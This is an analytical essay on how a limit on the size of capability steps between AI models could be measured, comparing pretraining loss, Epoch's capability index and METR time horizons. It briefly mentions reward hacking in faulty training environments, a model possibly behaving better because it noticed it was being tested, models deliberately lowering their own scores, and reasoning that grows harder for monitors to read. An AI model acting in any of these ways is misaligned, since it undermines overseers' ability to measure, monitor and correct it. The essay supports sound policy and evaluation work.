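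Anthropic's own series offers some independent support. 机器之心 gives a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models in 2024 and early 2025, and 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Fable 5.2 reached 0.237, and an unreleased model of November 2026 reached 0.225. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased model. This comparison is crude because only the later period includes unreleased models, but it fits METR's view that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's.

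Capability indices show no matching break. In a research note that Techkoll describes, METR staff suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working on a task. Improving at this can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss. The staff hypothesize that OpenAI's earlier gains came mostly from this skill and its recent ones mostly from lower loss, in which case total capability could have risen steadily throughout.

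Equal falls in loss may not be equal steps. Text is partly unpredictable, so loss has a floor that no model can get below, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor is 0.5, a fall from 0.90 to 0.88 removes 5% of the avoidable loss, while a fall from 0.70 to 0.68 removes 10%. A limit fixed at 0.02 would therefore allow proportionally larger steps as models approach the floor.

### Gains that loss misses

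Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December. He welcomed the publication of OpenAI's figures and released Anthropic's in return, but he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. As evidence, he compares loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* sets its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

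| Model | Pretraining loss, on its developer's own test | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

With GPT-4o as the baseline, a limit of 0.02 on the drop in pretraining loss would have blocked GPT-4.5, whose loss was 0.028 lower and whose score was 10 points higher. It would have allowed o3, whose loss was only 0.002 lower but whose score was 22 points higher, a larger gain than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

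*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A step limit needs the upper bound because it has to rule out a much stronger successor, and a small change in loss cannot rule one out.

The same pattern appears among Anthropic's latest models. Fable 5.1 had a loss 0.002 lower than Fable 5 and scored 4.7 points higher on the index. The unreleased November model had a loss 0.012 lower than Fable 5.2 and scored 6.9 points higher. The index rose by about 24 points per 0.01 reduction in loss in the first step and about 6 in the second, so a regulator could not use a fixed rate to convert a limit on loss into a limit on the index.

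### Comparing companies

A loss figure depends on the *tokeniser*, the program that divides text into tokens. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000. A tokeniser that cuts text into smaller pieces gives the model more predictions to make, but each tends to be easier. Davidmanheim says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models have a lower loss per token and would look closer to any shared limit on loss than they are.

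Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes removes most of this problem. Suppose two companies test their models on the same 1,000 bytes of text. Company A's tokeniser splits the text into 250 tokens, and its model's average loss is 0.9 per token. Company B's tokeniser splits it into 400 tokens, and its model's average loss is 0.6 per token. A's total loss is 225, or 0.225 per byte, and B's is 240, or 0.240 per byte. A's model therefore predicts the text slightly better, even though its loss per token is much higher.

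Loss per byte helps only if both companies use the same text. Each now tests on its own private code, and Faisal reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. A fall of 0.02 is about 2% of GPT-4o's loss but 7% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, so the same d would be far looser for Anthropic. A shared text would solve this, but it would have to stay out of every company's training data, since a model trained on the text predicts it unusually well. An outside body could keep the text secret and run the tests, but it would need access to each company's base models.

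A limit that compares each company's new model only with that company's previous model avoids much of the difficulty. The company would have to keep the same tokeniser and text for both measurements, or remeasure the baseline whenever either changes.

### Making the loss look worse

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that companies could raise the reported loss without weakening the finished model. 机器之心 lists several of his examples. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of training, and changing that schedule changes the loss. They could add a second training objective, or switch to text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage instead of predicting the next token. They could also let the format of the test text become less like that of the training text. Companies might have legitimate reasons for some of these changes, so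 a company could end up gaming the limit without intending to.

Customers do not pay for low pretraining loss, so a company loses almost nothing if its figure is worse. Lowering its score on a capability index would hurt the company more, because it would have to either sell a worse product or lie about its results.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme case in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it gives any token containing Z a probability of zero, which makes its loss infinite. In a subtler version, a model gives a probability of one in a billion to a token it could have predicted easily, so its loss on that token is about 20.7. If that token makes up one in a thousand of the test text, average loss rises by about 0.02, which would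 hide a full step under the limit in the example.

Auditors could read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to recover abilities the company had hidden. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would probably notice egregious cases. They are less sure about changes such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, where it may be unclear what counts as gaming. In the comments on his post, Davidmanheim agrees that deliberately sabotaging a model's loss on a known text would be easy, but considers loss harder to game than most other plausible measures.

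A step limit offers some protection against misreporting that a fixed ceiling does not. If a company inflates its new model's loss by 0.02, the next limit is measured from that inflated figure. Inflating the next model's loss by 0.02 as well hides nothing further, because the two errors cancel. To hide another 0.02, the company would have to inflate the loss by 0.04, and the distortion would grow with each generation until an auditor would almost certainly notice it.

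### The push towards reinforcement learning

The third drawback is that companies under a loss limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning. They could train smaller, cheaper base models and do much more post-training, or even move some ordinary next-token prediction into post-training, where the limit would not count it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

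Kaplan thinks this route could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that score a model's behaviour. If one of them rewards the wrong behaviour, heavy training amplifies the mistake and can teach the model to pursue scores for their own sake. Anthropic has linked some of its recent alignment incidents to faulty environments. By contrast, Kaplan says that experience with several generations of Claude suggests stronger base models generalise better from alignment training.

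Kaplan supports this with automated audits of four models that went through post-training together. 机器之心 gives their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The scores improve as the base model gets stronger. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also covers only half of the argument, because it varies the strength of the base model but does not show what happens when a company applies much more reinforcement learning to a weak one.

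Stronger pretraining carries its own risk, because OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan acknowledges this, and also that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning better than earlier models could. But he expects monitors to improve along with the models they watch, and he thinks it is riskier overall to limit pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted. Pachocki and Kaplan disagree mainly about which stage of training is more dangerous, and the published evidence is too limited to settle the question.

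### The AI Futures Project's verdict

Larsen and colleagues assess a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They conclude that this would be good, but less good than other ways of pacing AI, and that a loss limit could be part of a better set of rules. They would want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, but Pachocki's post does not provide for one.

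They consider several of the objections minor. They think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test text, which would make losses comparable across companies. The unknown floor on loss and the weak link between loss and particular dangers make it hard to decide when to impose a limit, but they believe the case for slowing down is already clear. They accept that companies might be able to game the standard, and hope later amendments would improve it. They worry more about an overhang of unused training methods, though they reply that the delay would still provide extra time.

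Larsen and colleagues reply to the objection about post-training that it makes the proposal incomplete but not harmful, unless a loss limit displaces better rules. That is a reasonable defence of a temporary cap, which slows one source of progress even if others continue. It is a weaker defence of a step limit, which has to keep the whole difference between two models small. They themselves find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, and such a model could have exactly the same pretraining loss as its predecessor.

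## Benchmark scores and capability indices as the measure

A finished model's test scores include the gains from post-training, which pretraining loss does not capture and training compute barely reflects. The simplest capability limit uses a single benchmark. If the last model scored 62% and the limit is 10 percentage points, the next model may score up to 72%.

### Why percentage points are poor units

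Going from 50% to 60% on a test is worth twice as many points as going from 90% to 95%. But it removes only a fifth of the model's errors, while going from 90% to 95% removes half of them. Statisticians often use log-odds instead, where p is the share of correct answers:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

On a log-odds scale, the step from 50% to 60% is about 0.41 and the step from 90% to 95% is about 0.75. A limit of 10 percentage points would therefore be much looser for strong models than for weak ones. It would allow a step of 0.41 from a baseline of 50%, but a step of 2.50 from a baseline of 89%. Once the baseline reached 90%, the limit would block nothing, because no model can score more than 100%.

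A regulator could set the limit in log-odds, but this does not help when a test *saturates*, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to separate them. If the baseline model answers 490 of 500 questions correctly, a slightly better model and a far better one might both get 495. The last few questions may also be faulty. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that such faults can put a benchmark's real ceiling well below 100%. In ExploitGym, models try to turn 898 known software flaws into working attacks, but the benchmark's creators estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws permit the required attack, so Epoch AI treats 65% as full marks.

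Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so a law that named one would soon have to name another. Designers can make a test last longer by including questions that range widely in difficulty, but *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that this leaves few questions at any one level, so the results there are noisy. A step limit needs a test that covers several generations and measures small differences between neighbouring models, and such a test needs a great many questions.

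### Contamination and training towards the test

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, for example because someone posted them online. The model can then recall answers instead of working them out. A company can also train towards a test by choosing training tasks that closely resemble the benchmark's. Scores then rise faster than the broader ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Epoch AI accepts that its index overestimates some models for this reason, and says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models (those anyone can download) optimise for benchmarks more aggressively.

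Under a step limit, an inflated score for the new model may lead the regulator to block a harmless step, while an inflated score for the baseline loosens the limit. Suppose the baseline's true score is 60% but contamination raises it to 68%. A limit of 10 points would then allow an uncontaminated successor to score 78%, a real gain of 18 points. As under a compute limit, a company could benefit from inflating its baseline. Here it could do so by training its current model, but not its next one, towards the test. It would benefit even more if the next model scored below its true ability because the company or the model itself deliberately lowered the score.

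The best protection is to retest both models on questions that neither was trained on. This replaces the inflated baseline score and takes little effort if the company still has the old model. It does not correct for training towards a benchmark's general style, since new questions in that style would still favour the model trained that way.

### How an index combines many tests

An index can outlast any single benchmark because its makers can add harder tests as models master the old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

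P = σ(a(C − D))

P is the score that a model should get on a benchmark. C is the model's capability, which is its index score, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, a, determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. In log-odds, the formula becomes a straight line:

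ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = a(C − D)

Each index point therefore adds the slope, a, to the log-odds. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. For a model that scores 50% on each, a gain of 5 index points would raise its score to about 60% on WeirdML and 74% on ARC-AGI.

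The formula also makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A took only test 1, model C took only test 2, and model B took both. Both tests have a slope of 0.1 here to keep the arithmetic simple.

- B scores 73% on test 1, which is a log-odds of +1, so B is 10 points above that test's difficulty.
- B scores 27% on test 2, a log-odds of −1, so B is 10 points below that test's difficulty. Test 2 is therefore 20 points harder than test 1.
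- A scores 50% on test 1 and C scores 50% on test 2, so each matches the difficulty of its test, and C is 20 points more capable than A.

Epoch AI does this for all models and benchmarks at once and also estimates the slopes. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of capability. The calculation uses only test scores, not release dates or compute figures.

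Test scores alone do not determine where the scale's zero lies or how large a point is. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, 20 points apart. A limit of 5 points between generations would allow a step one quarter the size of the gap between those two models.

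### The 2026 revision

Until the autumn of 2026, Epoch AI looked for the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted the benchmark scores. It now uses a Bayesian method, which produces a large collection of plausible sets. A model's published score is its average capability over the collection, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of values. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

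The direct comparisons are the more useful change for a step limit. Epoch AI can find the probability that one model is more capable than another by counting how often the first scores higher across the plausible sets. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A regulator could use the same method to count how often the gain exceeds 5 points. The scores themselves changed by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

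A weakness of the new method is that the index is sensitive to how perfect scores are entered, as Tim H pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026). The formula never predicts a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI enters a perfect score as 99.9%. The log-odds of 99.9% is 6.9 and that of 99% is 4.6. On a test with a slope of 0.1, that difference alone would change a model's index by 23 points, although the model's other scores would reduce the effect. A step limit covers the strongest models, which are also the ones that get perfect scores most often.

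### What a 5-point limit would allow

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning had improved by about 6 points a year. A 5-point gain takes about four months at the recent rate and ten months at the older one.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174, up from the 169 of GPT-6 Astra, another company's model. This step exactly meets a 5-point limit if the baseline is the best model from any company. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 a score of 164. If that model is the baseline, the step is about 10 points, twice the limit, though the two scores come from different editions of the index.

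Fable 5.2 also scored above the trend that Epoch AI fitted to data from the start of September. That trend gives a score of about 168 for the model's release date, with a 90% prediction interval from roughly 164 to 174. Bogaart and colleagues call the jump notable but say it is only one data point.

Suppose that each of the two scores has a 90% interval of ±2.5 points. If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of squares:

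√(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.5

The true gain could then be anywhere from 1.5 to 8.5 points, which could mean either a minor update or more than half a year of progress. At the recent rate, a company that released a model every three months would gain 3.5 points each time, which is no larger than the measurement error.

The intervals that Epoch AI published with its September data, before the revision, suggest that ±2.5 is optimistic for the newest models.

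| Model | Index score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
| o1 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The interval for Fable 5 is about ±3.2. If two models had intervals that wide and independent errors, the interval for the difference between them would be about ±4.5, so a measured gain of 5 could reflect a true gain anywhere from 0.5 to 9.5. The intervals are narrowest near GPT-5, which has none because Epoch AI fixes its score, and they are wider for models further beyond it.

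Part of this widening would cancel out in a comparison. Suppose the scale beyond GPT-5 ought to be 10% longer than the index makes it. The scores of 169 and 174 would become 170.9 and 176.4. Each score is wrong by about 2 points, but the gain changes only from 5 to 5.5. Errors in the estimated difficulty of a benchmark also tend to affect two models in the same direction if both took it. If ρ is the correlation between the errors, the interval for the difference is

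± 2.5 × √(2(1 − ρ))

If the errors in the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on the gain is ±2.5. With a correlation of 0.8, it is about ±1.6, so a measured gain of 5 would mean a true gain between 3.4 and 6.6. Giving both models exactly the same tests should raise the correlation, and a regulator could require this. If test material contaminated only one model's training data, the resulting error would not cancel, and the published intervals do not cover it.

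A rule would also have to specify who bears the risk of error. If a measured gain of exactly 5 points passes, there is about a one-half chance that the true gain is over the limit, however narrow the interval. If the company must show that this chance is at most 5%, the measured gain can be no more than 1.5 points, assuming independent errors of ±2.5. If the regulator must instead show with the same confidence that the company broke the limit, any measured gain up to 8.5 points passes. Who has the burden of proof would matter more in practice than whether the limit was 4 points or 6.

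### Does capability have a natural scale?

Test results can show that one model is better than another, but even with a perfectly precise index, how far apart they are depends on the curve that the statistician chose. A balance can show that a 10-kilogram object weighs as much as two 5-kilogram objects, but there is no equivalent test for improvements in AI. Epoch AI assumes that scores on every benchmark follow an S-shaped curve that varies only in position and slope. *Item Response Theory for NLP* (2024), a tutorial on using the method to test language models, lists this kind of fixed curve among the method's main limitations.

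To see how much the choice can matter, replace the index C with a new scale that doubles every 20 points:

X = 100 × 2^((C − 130) ÷ 20)

The new scale ranks every model in the same order and, with a suitably altered curve, predicts exactly the same test scores. But the step from 130 to 135 on the old scale is a gain of 19 on the new one, and the step from 170 to 175 is a gain of 76. A fixed limit of 5 points on the old scale therefore allows four times as large a gain on the new scale at 170 as at 130, and nobody can tell from the test scores which scale is right.

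Equal gains on a capability index may not mean equal increases in risk. Epoch AI says that a 10-point jump on its index should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, but that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. When it launched the index, 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could finish. Harm could rise even faster than task length, or hardly at all until a model gains a particular dangerous capability.

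Some evidence suggests that the scale is not badly distorted. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, found that capability rose in a straight line over time, even though the method uses no dates. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people write new benchmarks to distinguish between the models of the time, which could by itself keep the line fairly straight or bend it. Epoch AI found that the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. If the new benchmarks of that period mostly tested reasoning, some of the acceleration may come from the choice of tests.

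A step limit can work without a natural scale because it compares models that are close together. On the doubling scale above, the step from 175 to 180 is only about a fifth larger than the step from 170 to 175. Any smooth change of scale has little effect over such short distances, so a successor 10 points ahead has taken a much larger step than one 5 points ahead on almost any reasonable version of the scale. The meaning of 5 points changes over the years, so a regulator would have to review the limit from time to time. It could translate points into months of recent progress or into results on particular tests.

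The lack of a natural scale is a problem for the alternatives too. A FLOP is a definite unit, but nobody thinks that every doubling of training compute adds the same risk. The objection is a good reason to doubt that 5 points is a safe step at every level of capability, but it doesn't justify preferring compute.

### Changing the tests

Adding benchmarks keeps the index useful, but it also changes old scores. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced 13 newly tracked benchmarks, seven of which feed into the index. Because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, a new result for one model can shift the scores of other models that nobody has retested.

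The measured step between two models can change from one edition of the data to the next. In Epoch AI's data on models released up to December 2025, GPT-5.1 scores 150.3 and GPT-5.2 scores 152.0, a step of 1.8 points before rounding. In the data from September 2026, they score 149.6 and 153.3, a step of 3.7. The step roughly doubled although neither model had changed. Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the earlier edition and slightly behind it in the later one. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from the 166 that Lee reported to 169 by November.

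A regulator could avoid most of the trouble by calculating both scores from the same data on the same day and treating its decision as final. Otherwise a company might build a model that passes with a step of 4.5 points and learn a few months later that the step was 6 points. The regulator would also have to choose the tests in advance. Epoch AI's rules require only four usable scores per model, so a company that chose which results to publish could omit the tests on which its new model had improved most.

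### Companies' own versions

Companies can calculate a capability index for models that outsiders have never seen. Anthropic's version, sometimes called the AECI, uses Epoch AI's method and adds the company's own benchmarks. Online notes titled *Epoch AI* say the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. At first, Anthropic published the results only as a plot, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values read off that plot.

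Questions in internal benchmarks are less likely to have leaked onto the internet, and a company can keep writing harder ones. But outsiders cannot check these benchmarks, and the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's because few tests connect the internal results to the public ones. On Anthropic's index, o3 is 22 points above GPT-4o in the scores that Kaplan compared with pretraining loss, but it is only 18 points above in Epoch AI's September data. A 20-point limit would therefore prohibit the step from GPT-4o to o3 on Anthropic's index but allow it on Epoch AI's.

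If each company could use its own index, it could include more tests from the areas where its next model had improved least. An outside evaluator could prevent this by fixing the set of internal tests before training begins and running them on both models. The evaluator would need access to unreleased models, but any limit that covers internal use requires such access anyway.

### General and hazard-specific indices

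A general index can rise slowly while one dangerous ability rises fast. In a simplified example, an index is the average of 40 tests, two of which measure skill at cyberattacks. If a new model scores 20 percentage points higher on those two and the same on the rest, its average rises by 1 point. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch's general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch had to add 34 to build a separate Cyber ECI.

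Models also have uneven strengths in ordinary subjects. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, and Fable 5.1 164 overall and 167 for software engineering. Astra therefore scores 2 points higher than Fable 5.1 on the general index but 3 points lower on the software index. A model built only for biology could score low enough overall to stay within a general limit, however good it was at designing pathogens.

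An index for a specific domain can detect when a model is ahead of the trend, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit known software flaws. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in the same month, was about three months ahead. If the cyber index rises at roughly the general rate of 14 points a year, seven months equals about 8 points, so the unexpected part of the step alone would have exceeded a 5-point limit.

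A regulator might still have missed the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 at the time. Many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare the two models were close to saturation, and the gap became clear only after researchers released harder ones. Some evaluators had also tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, rather than the much stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners. Both versions came from the same training effort, so a limit on cyber capability would have to specify which one to test.

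Test saturation seems to be getting worse. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which introduces a benchmark based on real systems, says that models solve a growing share of the tasks in established tests of offensive cyber skills, which makes it harder to tell how capable the strongest models are. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. Companies did report far more flaws after Mythos Preview appeared, but they had also started spending far more on looking for them.

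Safeguards make dangerous abilities harder to measure. Claude Fable 5 declines some requests that look dangerous, and an evaluator can either count the refusal as a failure or pass the task to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded such a switch on about 8% of the tasks in its index. The resulting score describes the product that customers get. A step limit should probably be based on scores from the model without its safeguards, because company staff may use it that way and a thief could try to remove the safeguards.

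Epoch AI's specific indices have a limitation that matters for rules lasting several years. It scales each one to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. A sudden jump in one subject still shows, but if cyber skills improved twice as fast as everything else year after year, the scaling would hide it. A regulator would need an index with its own fixed scale for each hazard, and could then apply a separate limit to each:

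C_h(new) − C_h(old) ≤ d_h for every hazard h

Here C_h is the model's capability in hazard h, and d_h is the largest gain allowed. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* shows that a single statistical model can estimate several abilities. But each estimate rests on fewer tests, so it is less precise. More limits also mean more false alarms. If each of four independent measurements has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a breach, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. Looser limits would reduce false alarms but let through more of the sudden jumps that hazard-specific indices are meant to catch.

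## The length of tasks a model can finish as the measure

METR measures a model's capability in terms of the time a skilled person needs to do a task. Anyone can picture that unit, whereas a point on a capability index has no meaning outside the index. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

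### From timed people to a time horizon

METR uses self-contained tasks that a program can score automatically, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They average about five years of relevant experience, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR has no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

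Next, the model attempts the tasks, usually six times each. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the task's length, t:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log2 t

A more capable model has a higher α. The slope, β, is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds equal 0, and the 80% horizon is the length at which they equal ln 4, or about 1.39.

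*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's first estimates for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Going from the shorter time to the longer one takes 2.45 doublings, and the log-odds of success fall by 1.39, so β is about 0.57. The curve then predicts that GPT-5 succeeds on 66% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 26% of those at eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model spends on it. METR says that when agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

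### Results and revisions

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They tested twelve models released since 2019 on 170 tasks, of which 66 were new and short and the rest came from two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST. The length of tasks that models could finish, called their horizon, had doubled about every seven months, and perhaps faster since 2024. The best models, such as o3, had reached about 110 minutes.

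In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. With the larger suite, the estimated doubling time for task length since 2019 stayed at about seven months, but the estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* give later estimates for individual models.

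| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR published its latest revision on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

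### The limit as a ratio

A horizon limit would take the form

h(new) ÷ h(old) ≤ k

where h is each model's horizon and k is the largest multiple that the rule allows.

A ratio suits the horizon for the same reason that it suits training compute: both grow exponentially. Suppose that the horizon doubles every four months and that a rule instead allowed each generation to add 2 hours. A company whose model had a one-hour horizon could go to 3 hours, which is more than six months of progress. A company at 40 hours could go to 42, which is about nine days of progress. With a ratio, the allowance is worth the same amount of time at every level. If the horizon doubles every T months, a generation uses up its allowance in

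T × log2 k months

With k = 2, the allowance lasts four months if the doubling time is four months, and seven if it is seven. The rule therefore becomes more restrictive when progress speeds up, as a loss limit does.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By the estimates in the table, its horizon was about 2.3 times as long, so a limit of k = 2 would have blocked it.

### How sure a regulator could be

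METR (2026), in a March note on its statistical assumptions, puts the uncertainty in a horizon at often about a factor of 2 either way. A factor of 2 is one doubling, so if the errors in two horizons are independent, the combined error is

√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 doublings, and 2^1.41 ≈ 2.7

The ratio of two such horizons is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 2.7 either way. A measured ratio of 2 could reflect a true ratio from 0.75 to 5.3. If horizons double every four months, the new model could be anything from slightly worse than the old one to almost ten months ahead of it.

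The estimate for Opus 4.6 was less certain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 2.8 to 12.2 hours. If the errors are independent, the true ratio of Opus 4.6's task length to Opus 4.5's is between about 0.7 and 14.

As with a capability index, some of this error cancels if both models take the same tests. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, a factor of 2 error in each horizon becomes a factor of about 1.55 error in their ratio. An error that lengthens every task by the same proportion cancels completely. METR thinks its timings are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. That bias matters a good deal for estimating what a model can do in two hours, but hardly at all for a step limit.

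*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times would affect the results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which is encouraging for a rule based on ratios. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, those people would have finished sooner, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are and the measured growth would be too small.

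Revisions to the measurement do not fully cancel out in the ratio between two models. On the old suite, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138, a ratio of 2.1. On the new suite, the horizons are 320 and 214, a ratio of 1.5. With GPT-5 as the baseline and k = 2, Opus 4.5 fails on the old suite and passes on the new one. The software that runs the tests can also affect the ratio. When METR ran the old tasks on two different systems, the ratio of Opus 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 2.4 on one and 1.6 on the other, although most of that difference is probably noise. In March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less, which changed the ratios between them.

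As with an index, a regulator would have to fix the method in advance and measure both models together. METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a model. It spends part of that time checking for *reward hacks*, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

### A unit with a meaning outside the test

The horizon's main attraction is that people who know nothing about benchmarks can understand it. A minister can roughly grasp the difference between a model that can do an afternoon's work and one that can do a week's, but would struggle with the difference between 169 and 174 on an index. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a common measure for comparing very different kinds of task. Nguyen and Fithian credit METR's chart, which uses this measure, with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown, whose supporters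 included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

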